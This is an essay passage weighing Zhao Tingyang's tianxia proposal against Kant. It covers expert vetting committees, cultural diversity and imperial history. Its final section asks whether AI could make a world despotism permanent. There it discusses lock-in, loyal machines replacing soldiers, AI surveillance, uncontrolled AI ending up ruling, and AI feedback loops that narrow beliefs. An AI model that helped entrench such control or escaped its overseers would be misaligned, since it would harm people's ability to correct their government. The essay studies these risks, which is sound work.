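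Iran's Guardian Council shows how much a vetting body depends on who appoints its members. The council checks laws against Islam and the constitution and decides who may run for office. In the 2021 presidential election it approved seven of the 592 people who registered. The Supreme Leader chooses six of its twelve members. Parliament elects the other six, but from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. Iranians could vote freely among the seven and still have little chance of electing anyone the Leader seriously opposed. Ownby remarks that one might see the Chinese Communist Party in the role of Zhao's committees, though he adds that people in China do not vote to set the agenda. A ruling party that believed it had superior knowledge could describe itself in Zhao's terms.

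Nobody in Zhao's scheme can overrule the expert committees, and this conflicts with his best argument for democracy. He thinks democracies are less prone to violent revolution because people who chose a bad government have to take responsibility for it, whereas a government with full authority gets the full blame when things go wrong. If experts can reject whatever the people choose, the people will have good reason to blame the experts but no peaceful way to remove them.

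Zhao could answer that constitutional courts also let a few unelected people defeat a majority. But judges apply a published text, which the people can amend, and they normally explain their decisions. In Germany, each house of parliament elects half of the Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds majority, so one party usually cannot choose them alone. The judges serve a single term of up to twelve years, so they have no reappointment to seek. Zhao could borrow these appointment rules, but giving his experts something like a constitution to apply would be harder, because there is no agreed text of the best current knowledge.

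### Room for critics

Free public criticism could correct the committees, but Zhao's theory of publicracy gives rulers an excuse to ignore it. He writes that most people's consciousness is the consciousness that algorithms promote. If so, a government can dismiss any protest as manufactured by a platform. The theory also undermines the first stage of smart democracy, because the same people would cast both votes. A company that can make voters like one candidate can presumably make them dislike another.

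Hanafi thought Zhao's picture of democracy was too bleak to explain social movements, which keep producing ecological, economic and political alternatives. Zhao said he respected such movements and saw them as spontaneous democracy, but feared they sometimes demand more than a state or the world can provide. He preferred a "cool democracy" based on knowledge.

Hanafi also asked about political freedom. He had grown up in Syria, where the ruling Baath party called its system "popular" democracy. He approved of the special seats in parliament for workers and peasants, but people had hardly any freedom of speech and could barely form parties or associations unless they accepted the ruling elite's ideology. He asked where "smart" democracy stood between this system and "liberal" democracy, by which he meant one that protects these freedoms. Zhao answered that labels such as liberal and popular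 express rival values and may increase conflict. He would rather rely on intelligence built into the system.

That answer leaves out criticism from outside the committee, which the system needs. Zhao wants committee members to debate under Habermas's conditions for rational discussion, but he does not say that they must publish their reasons or listen to outsiders. Suppose fifteen experts each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a proposal correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, because they learned the same faulty theory or fear the same official, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, however many experts there are. Outside critics are most likely to notice a mistake the members share, but they can safely point it out only if they have the freedoms Hanafi listed.

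### Wants and needs

Zhao also had a deeper reason for wanting experts, which he gave in reply to Walter Pfannkuche's objection that the test of the people's hearts is circular because it again requires everyone to agree. Zhao distinguished what people want from what they need. He said that there are far fewer good things than people want, that a world that followed the majority's desires would exhaust and destroy itself, and that only reason, not public opinion, could save it. He later told Neuhäuser that he regretted comparing the people's hearts to Rousseau's general will. By the people's hearts he now meant roughly what meets everybody's needs, which is much narrower than what they desire.

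Smart democracy would avoid the circle in practice by substituting the committees' judgement for an agreement that nobody can obtain. "The people's hearts" would then mean whatever the experts thought people needed. This comes close to the paternal government that Kant condemned.

Zhao's voters have more power than Kant's subjects, who can only wait. They propose their own goals, and the experts cannot impose a plan that nobody voted for. An engineer who rejects a bridge because it would collapse is not treating anyone like a child. But Zhao told Neuhäuser that too many free lunches spoil people. An expert committee that rejected a popular pension scheme for that reason would be acting like the paternal ruler Kant criticized, even if it called the scheme unfeasible. To prevent this, Zhao would have to limit the experts to judging feasibility and have someone else check that they kept to that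 limit.

Stefan Gosepath's criticism of the Confucian father who knows best also applies to the committees. Zhao wanted to remove such hierarchy from tianxia, but his committees bring some of it back. Authority based on expertise is less objectionable than a father's, since people who know no medicine can still see that a doctor's patients keep dying. But Zhao's voters cannot replace their committees the way patients can change doctors.

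Robin Celikates doubted that any such authority could settle political conflict. He argued that people who disagree deeply cannot appeal to a standard of rightness or common interest fixed before the conflict, because they disagree about the standard too. He thought that relying on an elite with superior knowledge and virtue would make tianxia less of a political order. Zhao and colleagues record that Zhao accepted one of his points, that ethical rightness does not by itself make a government legitimate. Knowledge does not by itself give a committee authority over the people its decisions affect, either.

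Neuhäuser proposed human rights as a candidate for what the people's hearts contain, and asked what procedure could establish them. Zhao replied that rights are necessary but cannot support a good society without duties. Yet a published list of rights would give the committees, or preferably a separate court, something definite to apply. It would also fill a gap in the scheme, which tests whether people want a measure and whether it would work, but not whether it wrongs anyone. Kant's unequal war tax could pass both tests, since most voters might be exempt and officials would know how to collect it from everyone else.

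With such a court in place, the experts would not need a final veto. In Britain, the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent. Zhao's committees could have a similar power to delay a proposal, publish their reasons and make the public vote again. Voters would then have to hear the experts but could still overrule them. A determined majority could therefore go ahead with a foolish plan, which Zhao would probably find unacceptable because he wants knowledge to have "the final word".

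## Would different cultures survive?

Every people would be a minority in a worldwide vote, and most would be a very small one. Even India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's population. Zhao nevertheless promises that tianxia would not make peoples alike. Zarrow finds that Zhao's scheme leaves far more room than Kang Youwei's for cultures to develop in their own ways. The promise matters to the dispute with Kant because one of the five conditions is that there are separate peoples with their own laws, languages and religions.

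### Harmony and sameness

Zhao's best argument rests on a distinction between harmony and sameness that Chinese writers drew long before the first emperor. He takes one version from a debate of around 530 BC, in which a duke says he values people who share his opinions, because sameness is harmony. His minister Yanzi replies that the two are different. Yanzi says that a cook makes good soup from different ingredients, that nobody could bear to eat soup made by adding water to water, and that music needs both high and low notes. In another ancient text, the historian Shi Bo says that harmony makes things flourish and sameness makes them perish.

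Yanzi and Shi Bo were both talking about government. In a later passage that Zhao doesn't quote, Yanzi explains that when a ruler approves of something partly wrong, a good minister points out the fault. Shi Bo was explaining that King You, who was killed in 771 BC, was heading for ruin because he preferred flatterers to people who would contradict him. The distinction therefore supports free criticism as well as cultural variety, and Zhao could have used it when Hanafi asked him about political freedom.

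Yanzi's soup is a less comfortable model for a world of peoples because peoples, unlike ingredients, would have views on how they were combined. The cook decides what to add and what to reduce, and the ruler eats the result. A world centre in the cook's position could preserve every culture and still decide how much of each it wanted.

Zhao also asks for more than coexistence. He describes cooperation as "live-and-let-live", whereas in harmony each party lives only if it lets the other live. X and Y are in harmony when X gains if Y gains and loses if Y loses. This would give each people a strong reason to help the others, but also a reason to meddle, because its neighbours' schools and birth rates would affect its own fortunes. Some peoples would rather have no relationship with others. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island drive visitors away, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary.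 India, which governs the surrounding islands, forbids outsiders to approach. That policy fits "live-and-let-live", but Zhao's stronger principle has no obvious place for it.

### Which cultures can exist together?

Zhao told Hanafi that "compatibility" translates his idea better than "harmony". He compared the idea to compossibility, a term from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Two things are compossible if they can exist in the same world. Leibniz thought God considered all the possible worlds and created the best, which Zhao describes as the one with the richest collection of compossible beings. By this standard, a world order is better the more variety it can hold.

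But Leibniz also used compossibility to explain why some possible things do not exist. They do not fit with the rest. Suppose three peoples live along a river, and each has a way of farming that takes 40 per cent of the water. Any two can live side by side, but all three would need 120 per cent. Three equally rich combinations are possible, and each leaves one people out. Leibniz could rely on God to choose, but in tianxia the world centre would have to.

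Zhao would probably answer that the three peoples could adjust. Hopwood-Phillips quotes his claim that the cultures of early China had "no incompatibilities that could not be reviewed and reconciled", and objects that Tibetans have resisted assimilation since the seventh century. "Reconciled" also covers very different outcomes. The three peoples might all install better irrigation, or one of them might give up growing rice. If its songs, festivals and marriage customs all follow the rice harvest, it will lose much of its culture too.

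Religion is a hard case for tianxia's tolerance. In his exchange with Debray, Zhao traced that tolerance to a Chinese polytheism "with almost equal respect to every god". He told Hanafi that people in China, except in "the Muslim area", do not hate other people's gods and often add them to their own. That is a large exception for a theory of the whole world, because more than half of humanity is Christian or Muslim. Someone who believes in one God cannot add others, but she can leave her neighbours' temples alone, so a world order would do better to require peaceful conduct than equal respect for every god.

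### One institution from the world to the family

In his 2009 paper, Zhao also demands uniformity, since he wants the world, states and families to be forms of "one universal institution". He complains, fairly, that the United States practises democracy at home but not in its dealings with other countries. Yet he could make that complaint without requiring every people to have the same kind of government.

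For support, Zhao turns to Mozi, a philosopher of the fifth century BC who thought that conflicting opinions cause disorder and that order must come from above. Mozi called this doctrine *shangtong* (尚同), which translators often render as "conforming upward". The second character, *tong*, is the word Yanzi and Shi Bo use for the sameness they condemn. Zhao follows Yanzi on culture and Mozi on government, which works only if people can keep culture and government separate.

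Different cultures can sometimes survive under a common government. Citizens of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small Swiss canton, vote on their laws by raising their hands at an open-air assembly. Only men could take part at first, and in the spring of 1990 they voted again to keep women out. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court overruled them later that year. Women joined the assembly in 1991, and it still meets every April. The court changed the canton's political rules without destroying the custom, and few people would now say the court was wrong.

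The Six Nations of the Grand River, in Ontario, fared worse. They belong to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, whose clan mothers choose the chiefs and can remove them. In 1924 the Canadian government shut down the traditional council and replaced it with one elected only by men. This took power from women and broke a tradition that was also part of the people's religion and family life, though officials could describe it as bringing a universal institution to a people that lacked it. The Haudenosaunee could not change their form of government without also losing part of their culture.

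Zhao says that tianxia would adopt any value "that proves universally good", wherever it came from, rather than universalize Chinese values. Equal voting rights for men and women would be a strong candidate. The Swiss case shows why he might want such a rule, but an official who mistakes his own country's institutions for universal values can do great harm, as the Canadian case shows.

### A state that rejects the common order

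A hypothetical mountain state has two million people who share a strict religion. Its constitution gives the last word to a council of clergy, who interpret divine law, and forbids any human authority to overrule them. The state threatens nobody and would like to join tianxia for flood relief and trade.

Under the Zhou rules as Zhao describes them, a theocracy can join because it is at peace with the members and nobody counts as a pagan. It may keep its worship, food laws and social norms. But the world government also examines each sub-state's political legitimacy, and the theocracy's constitution is a problem because nobody elects the clergy and they place divine law above universal law.

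Some people may regard their form of government as part of their faith. If the centre recognizes their state as it is, the world no longer has one institution at every level. If it demands a new constitution, they can still worship but lose a form of government that their faith includes. If it refuses recognition, they become outsiders, and Zhao's order is supposed to have none. Zhao promises to include every state, leave its religion intact and have the same institution everywhere, but he can keep only two of these promises to this state.

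The most reasonable course is to give up the uniform institution. The centre could recognize the state on a few conditions, such as keeping the peace, paying its contributions and letting people leave. The European Union has made a similar exception for Mount Athos, a self-governing community of about 2,000 Orthodox monks in Greece that women may not enter. When Greece signed its accession treaty in 1979, the other members recognized the community's special status, although their shared law already required equal treatment of men and women.

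Everyone on Mount Athos is a man who chose to live there, but the mountain state would have children. A right to leave is of little use to a sixteen-year-old girl who has lost her faith if she has no money and her school has taught her nothing about the outside world. Someone would have to make sure she could leave, and the clergy might see any inspector as an attack on their religion. If they regard abandoning the faith as a crime, either she must obey their constitution or someone must overrule it. A world order that values freedom should protect her right to leave. It could do so through a court with power over that right alone, which would interfere much less than a centre that supervised the whole society.

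### What later empires did

Zhao cites China after the Zhou as evidence that a large order can hold many cultures. He told Hanafi that the Han dynasty began a policy of "one country, many systems", which reduced conflict between cultures and religions and is part of a "living heritage" today.

The Qing dynasty offers the best support for him. According to Xu, it used Confucian rites to govern the eighteen provinces where most Han Chinese lived, and Tibetan Buddhism to unite Manchus, Mongols and Tibetans. The same ruler was an emperor to the Han, a Great Khan to the Mongols and a living bodhisattva, or Buddhist saint, to the Tibetans. In Elliott, Ge and colleagues' *The Great Unity Debate* (2025), a series of essays published by Harvard's Fairbank Center, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz agrees that the Qing kept its frontiers stable partly by preserving differences between peoples. He considers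 this policy in many ways the opposite of China's "aggressively assimilationist" policy today.

Zarrow answers that Zhao "wants to have it both ways". Zhao says the tianxia system ended in 221 BC but describes many later institutions in its terms. The later empires tolerated some peoples and forced others to assimilate. Zarrow doubts that the Dzungars, whom the Qing conquered, ever accepted the dynasty as the bearer of tianxia. Pomeranz calls what happened to them a deliberate massacre. The Qianlong emperor had his army kill them because they had been a powerful rival state and then rebelled, not because of their culture. They were Tibetan Buddhists, and he was a generous patron of that religion.

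*Cultural Diversity and Coercive Cultural Homogenization in Chinese History* (2019) argues that earlier rulers who unified China by force associated cultural diversity with political trouble and tried to make their subjects culturally uniform. They used mass killing and forced migration, suppressed rival schools of thought, took control of the writing of history, and standardized weights and measures.

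Even tolerant rulers could withdraw their tolerance. In the south-west, the Qing dynasty at first let hereditary headmen govern many local peoples, but in the 1720s it began replacing the headmen with its own officials. The Miao people of Guizhou province revolted in 1735. Pomeranz recalls a remark by the sociologist Pan Guangdan that many places in Guizhou have "peace" in their names because the province suffered so many campaigns of pacification.

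Preserving cultures from above can restrict people too. Zarrow points out that Qing prohibitions on intermarriage lasted into the twentieth century, correcting Zhao's statement that only the Song and Yuan dynasties limited it. The Qing also tried to keep Han settlers out of Manchuria and Inner Mongolia, but the settlers eventually came anyway, and Mongols now make up less than a fifth of Inner Mongolia's population. This is awkward for Zhao, who favours free migration. If just 2 per cent of a population of 100 million moves into the land of a neighbouring people of one million, the newcomers will outnumber the locals two to one. A world order may have to choose between free migration and letting small peoples remain the majority in their own lands.

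If Zhao counts the successes of later dynasties as evidence for his idea, he must also count their failures. These failures don't prove that a future tianxia would massacre or assimilate anybody, since the emperors answered to no court, Zhao did not design their governments, and European empires destroyed many peoples without any theory of tianxia. But the record suggests that a centre may protect different cultures for as long as doing so helps it rule, so peoples need self-government that the centre cannot cancel.

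Hong Kong is a recent example. In 1984 China promised Britain that the city would keep its own system for fifty years after its return in 1997. In 2020 the authorities in Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. People there still speak Cantonese and visit their temples and churches. But every June from 1990 to 2019, crowds also held candles in Victoria Park to remember the people the army killed in Beijing in 1989. Police banned the vigil in 2020, citing the pandemic, and its organizers disbanded the following year. The vigil was both a local custom and a political act, so under a promise to protect only customs, whoever decided what counted as a custom could have banned it.

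In *The Great Unity Debate*, the historian Wen-hsin Yeh reads current official doctrine as allowing China's peoples to express their remaining differences only if this does not weaken unity at a higher level. Zhao's theory is not official doctrine, but his exception for "political legitimacy" could have the same effect.

### Xu Jilin's new tianxia

Xu tries to repair the idea from within the Chinese tradition. He admits that the empire's expansion was full of violence and enslavement. He describes the old tianxia as three circles: an inner one governed by the emperor's officials, borderlands governed by hereditary rulers and headmen under the emperor, and an outer one of foreign states that sent tribute. Xu's new tianxia consists of sovereign states that treat one another as equals, with no centre or ranks. Inside China, he would give minority peoples more self-government and legal guarantees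 for their religions and languages.

The states would share what Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. A Buddhist, a Muslim and an atheist might all reject torture without agreeing about why it is wrong. Xu quotes Confucius's saying that a superior man is in harmony with others but does not try to be like them. Yanzi compared harmony to a soup in which a cook balances different ingredients. Xu keeps this idea of harmony among differences but drops the central authority that would do the balancing.

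He expects cultures to change. The Han Chinese, for example, once sat on mats, then adopted the folding stools of the Hu, nomadic peoples to the north and west, and later chairs with backs. A culture can survive a great deal of change if its members choose what to borrow.

Xu's version escapes Kant's objection, but only because nobody in it has supreme power. He says universal principles should limit sovereignty, yet he names no court or government that could enforce the limits. His equal states share a few principles and have no common head, which makes them very close to Kant's league, and Xu himself says that a plural world needs "Kantian universalism". His version lacks the authority Zhao wanted to restrain a superpower.

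Xu also gives a reason to doubt that such an authority could exist without making peoples more alike. He argues that a state needs "thick" common values to hold it together, while only a "thin" ethics is possible between states. Zhao wants to bring the whole world inside one system. If Xu is right, that system would need thick values that eight billion people do not share, and its government would be tempted to teach them. Switzerland and India hold together despite deep differences of language and religion, and Zhao could cite them in reply. But their citizens share a national loyalty, which took generations to form and which governments deliberately encouraged.

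### What sovereignty protects

China's neighbours show what a people can gain from having its own state. Koreans and Vietnamese borrowed Chinese writing, examinations and Confucian ethics, but they decided for themselves what to take. Hui (2023), in *'Getting Asia right'*, describes how carefully they guarded that independence. The Korean king T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity, and also to strengthen the forts and store supplies. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors when they addressed their own subjects. They had reason to be wary. The Ming had annexed Vietnam in 1407, and the Ming emperor had ordered his troops to destroy Vietnamese books and inscriptions. The Vietnamese drove the Ming out in 1428.

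In 1382 the Japanese prince Kanenaga used the language of tianxia against the Ming, writing that the world belongs to the world and "does not belong to a single ruler". This is a version of the ancient saying that Zhao cites to show that no nation is chosen. Kanenaga took it to mean that Japan need not kneel to China.

Sovereignty protects only the peoples who have it, and there are about 7,000 living languages but fewer than 200 sovereign states. Vietnam freed itself from the Ming, then captured the capital of its southern neighbour Champa in 1471 and later absorbed the rest of the country. Xu observes that nation-states try to create a single body of citizens, and that the largest group often mistakes its own history for everyone's. In 1794 the priest and politician Henri Grégoire reported that only about three million of France's roughly 28 million people spoke French properly. He recommended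 stamping out the other languages, and for generations teachers punished children who spoke Breton or Occitan at school.

Competition between states also makes them copy one another. Zhao told Hanafi that modern China devalued its own traditions because, under pressure from the rest of the world, it thought it had to modernize to survive. Kant valued rivalry between states because it made rulers leave people some freedom, but it has also pushed many peoples to give up old ways of life. A world order without military competition might spare them that pressure, which counts in Zhao's favour.

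Small peoples would also benefit if they could appeal to a body above their own government, as they sometimes can already. In the 1990s Nicaragua let a logging company into forests that belonged by custom to the Awas Tingni, an indigenous community. The community took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and won in 2001. Nicaragua handed over the title to the land in 2008. A stronger court might have made the government act sooner, but the judges did not need authority over Nicaragua's constitution, schools or army to decide who owned the forest.

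## Could AI make a world despotism permanent?

Zhao thinks the world can't build a tianxia system until AI and energy technology advance. In his 2024 interview he said that such a system needs particular material conditions, which grand moral declarations can't replace. He has said little about what the AI would do. He told Hanafi that a "super AI" might one day be added to human minds or work with them, and he hoped the result would be smarter and less ideological. He also imagined an AI-supported encyclopedia that would gather the knowledge of all civilizations and treat them with equal respect.

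Zhao also worries about technology. According to Zarrow, he accepts in *All under Heaven* that new technologies could support a higher level of despotism. He gives more space to how technology and globalization might produce a world autocracy than to how they might produce something better. He hopes that powerful states will lose their advantages as the knowledge they now monopolize spreads to everyone, so a ruler who kept the best technology to himself might stay dominant. Publicracy could be another route to lasting despotism. Zhao told Hanafi that the powerful sell people illusions and so create "one common mind". An AI that talked with billions of people every day could do this far more effectively than television.

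Still, Zhao does not expect domination to last. In the 2024 interview he quoted Mao Zedong's remark that where there is oppression there is resistance. He predicted that a power that kept making enemies would cause enough disorder to bring down its own hegemony. Kant similarly thought that soulless despotism finally decays into anarchy. Both predictions imply that nobody could rule the world as a despot forever. AI might make them false by removing the causes of decay.

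### Why earlier despotisms ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of life, could take over the world and keep it. In a summary he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world has been lucky.

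Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends on whether each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn weakens their faith. Soviet party members, for example, could see that people in the West were richer and happier. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. Caplan therefore considers "movement in the direction of world government" the great political danger.

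Kant argued that rivals make a ruler behave better, and Caplan adds that they also limit how long a bad regime lasts. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He put the chance at only 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, but at 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures are guesses, though the 250-fold difference suggests how much he thinks depends on having more than one country. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours considers 5 per cent too high, noting that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

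### What an AI-run institution might do

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether AI could remove these obstacles. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, but they leave open how likely anyone is to do so.

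They define lock-in as happening at a certain time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. *What is lock-in* quotes a simpler condition from Jess Riedel, one of the three, that values are locked in if an AGI "singleton" holds them and they do not change. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A tianxia centre run by such an AI would meet this condition, even if its founders had meant well.

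### Officials and soldiers

A despot needs other people to arrest, guard and tax his subjects, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government who were trying to seize power wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Finnveden and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful revolt. In the first, the government's supporters join in or stand aside, and in the second, they fight and lose. Replacing police and soldiers with machines loyal to the regime would prevent the first kind, and the second would be hopeless if the regime were strong enough. This reasoning is sound as long as the machines obey, but nobody can yet guarantee that. The three concede that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another, though they suspect that researchers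 could solve the problem with enough time and effort. If researchers failed and companies kept building more capable systems anyway, AI with goals nobody chose might end up ruling, and people would still not be free.

AI staff would also weaken a restraint that Kant valued, the ruler's need to govern through officials who follow published rules. A ruler with millions of AI assistants could decide each case as he pleased, however far away. He could also have them apply published law more consistently than human officials do, but he would no longer need to rely on published rules to govern.

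### The death of rulers

Kant pointed out that Marcus Aurelius, a good emperor, left Rome to Commodus, a bad one. An AI would not grow old, and its owners could keep copies in many places in case of accidents.

Copying also protects instructions from gradual corruption. Suppose each copy of an instruction has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an error. If a system keeps three copies and follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two copies contain errors, which has a chance of about 0.03 per cent. With five copies the chance is about 0.001 per cent. Each extra pair makes an error far less likely, so preserving a text or a computer program for a very long time is mostly a matter of money. This part of the case for lock-in is solid, provided that no single disaster or saboteur can reach most of the copies.

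Keeping an AI's values the same is harder than storing information, because the AI has to learn about a changing world and what it learns might alter its goals. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest restarting an original version whenever a difficult question comes up, or having many slightly different versions vote. A very cautious institution could avoid situations that might change its values, even if that meant stopping progress in philosophy. These methods might work, but nobody has tried them on an AI with that much power, and Finnveden and his colleagues are less certain about preserving values than about storing information.

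Human rulers might also live longer. Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change communist rule in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and his colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first.

AI could still make a considerable difference, because it might remove several causes at once. Suppose a regime faces four independent dangers, each with a 2 per cent chance of ending it in any year. It will last about 13 years on average. Without one of the dangers it will last about 17 years, without two 25, and without three 50. If nothing can end it, it will last indefinitely. Removing old age alone would do little to extend the regime's expected life, but it would extend it a great deal if loyal machines had already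 removed coups and revolts.

### Wealth without free subjects

Kant expected rulers to leave people some freedom because states need the wealth that free people produce. If machines did all the work more cheaply, a ruler could be rich without his subjects' help. Oil has already put some governments partly in this position. Saudi Arabia has long paid for much of its government from oil revenue and has not taxed its citizens' wages. But Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, so such wealth does not by itself make a government despotic.

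Even with AI, a society might not be able to keep inventing things without free discussion, because a regime that feared new ideas might have to restrict its machines' thinking too. A regime with rivals might then fall behind and lose, but a world government would have no rivals and could accept stagnation. Finnveden and his colleagues are most confident about lock-in on Earth because an institution willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid much of what might change its values.

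They also expect a society with AGI to become immensely rich, and people might not object to an unchangeable government if they all lived in luxury. Zhao told his 2024 interviewer that tianxia could not guarantee happiness and offered only the hope of less suffering. Kant would have objected even to a government that made everybody happy if its subjects had no rights against it.

### Control at a distance

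Kant based his 1795 warning on the claim that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. Surveillance has also required many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or about one for every 180. A world government with the same ratio would need about 45 million staff, not counting informers. AI that could read messages, follow conversations and recognize faces would do most of this work, and it might also watch the police.

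A government could use the same systems to find officials who ignored the law, which would help secure one of Kant's five conditions. It could also learn what people privately thought without letting them say it in public. Kant told rulers to welcome criticism because it would show them their mistakes, but a ruler who could listen to everyone's private conversations would no longer need a free press for that.

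A permanent world despotism might not need total surveillance. Finnveden and his colleagues think a dominant institution would only have to watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its reach. It could leave their religion, work and family life alone while still preventing them from changing who governed.

No experiment can test this argument about the distant future. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years, but he called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it cannot rule out every way in which values might drift. It puts the chance that a society could be stable for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more. A despotism could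 do terrible harm in a tiny fraction of that time, and even a thousand years would be effectively permanent for the people living under it.

### One common mind

People might also lock themselves into a belief without a despot forcing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) stud ​ies how this could happen when people learn from an AI that also learns from them.

Suppose villagers each measure the flow of a river, with some error, and report the result to an AI, which combines their reports and announces an estimate. Each villager treats the estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes his own measurement. He becomes more confident and reports back, and the AI counts his confidence as further evidence. The villagers and the AI keep recounting early errors in this way until new measurements hardly change the estimate.

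In the mathematical model, there are *N* − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The outcome depends on the product

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is greater than 1, the chance of that is zero. With 100 people and weights of 0.1 on both sides, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust is enough for a false belief to take hold. The result depends on people not noticing that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in larger groups, so a huge population does not automatically push the product above 1.

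They then ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and another copy played an authority that summarized their views. The simulated people discussed four controversial claims from the internet forum Reddit, including one about whether population decline is good for future generations. After repeated rounds of consultation, their views ended up close together near one extreme. But the simulated people were all copies of the same model, were instructed to consult the authority, and received no new evidence about the world.

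Qiu and colleagues found a less clear result in real conversations. They analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with early versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what people wrote. The variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three software updates they could study, though other measures disagreed about one of them. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred. Their data give some reason to suspect a feedback loop, but a narrower range of ideas is much less severe than a belief that nobody can change.

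This mechanism would be a serious problem for tianxia because Zhao's encyclopedia could become the single adviser in the middle. Suppose the encyclopedia learned from what all peoples wrote, all peoples learned from it, and the world centre then studied social trends to find out what was in people's hearts. The centre would find growing agreement that its own encyclopedia had helped to create. Equal respect for every civilization at the start would not prevent this. Several encyclopedias with different sources would help, as long as they did not copy one another.

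### A fixed definition of harm

Zhao's scheme could blur the difference between an AI that completes a task for people and one that governs them. An AI is completing a task when it tells an expert committee whether a dam will hold, but it is governing when it decides whose losses count as harm if the reservoir floods a valley. If the committee asked only whether the dam was "feasible", the AI might do both in a single answer.

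Suppose the founders of a tianxia system give an AI a definition of harm, enough machines to enforce it, and instructions to resist any change. The definition could be nuanced. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that founders could discuss thousands of borderline cases with an AI and then preserve its mind, so that later generations could ask it about situations nobody had foreseen. It would answer as the founders would have, even where they were wrong. In England, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife until judges changed the law in 1991. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. An AI that preserved the respectable opinion of 1950 would still ignore marital rape and treat homosexuality as an illness.

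Kant opposed this kind of permanence. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he asked whether a group of clergy could swear an oath to keep a religious doctrine unchanged for ever. He answered that no generation may prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors, even if the highest authority and solemn peace treaties confirm the agreement. He called such a contract a crime against human nature. An AI that enforced one generation's idea of harm on all later generations would be carrying out such a contract, even if it obeyed the published text and had no private will.

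Suppose instead that sub-states can amend the definition and suspend its enforcement. Finnveden and his colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI that worked this way might even help with the problem Kant considered most difficult, that human beings need a master who is himself human. Rival states that did not trust one another could jointly design an AI to enforce their agreement. If they succeeded, it would have no family to enrich and would stop when they lawfully told it to. No one can promise that much of a world president, but success depends on solving the problem of controlling AI.

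Sub-states would be safer if the AI's authority expired unless they renewed it. From 1689, England's Parliament passed Mutiny Acts authorizing military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep summoning Parliament. A world AI could likewise need permission each year from, say, two thirds of the sub-states. If a third could suspend enforcement, though, a group planning a war might switch off the inspectors first. If suspension took nine tenths, a centre could stay in power by favouring slightly more than a tenth of the members.

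None of this would work if the AI could rebuild itself without the members' consent, or if their governments all relied on it for advice. Even a hundred votes would be a poor check if the same AI had written the arguments behind all of them. Sub-states would need their own AI systems, their own experts and people free to criticize both.

### A race that somebody wins

Lock-in could happen even without a world authority, because states might race to develop AI until one of them won. A country that got far enough ahead could produce loyal machines faster than everyone else and never lose its lead. That country would be what Kant meant by a universal monarchy, one power that had outgrown the rest, and its values would become permanent without others' agreement. A tianxia system that stopped the race could prevent this. Finnveden and his colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary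 to keep bad values from being locked in later.

Anyone who wanted to rule the world would want the same powers. 80,000 Hours warns that global monitoring and enforcement against other dangers could centralize power, which a would-be tyrant might then capture. Suppose an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, while a world authority has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands. The authority's total risk would be about 9.5 per cent after 50 years, slightly lower than the race's, but about 18 per cent after 100 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a reason to prefer a temporary authority if there is any prospect that the race will become less dangerous.

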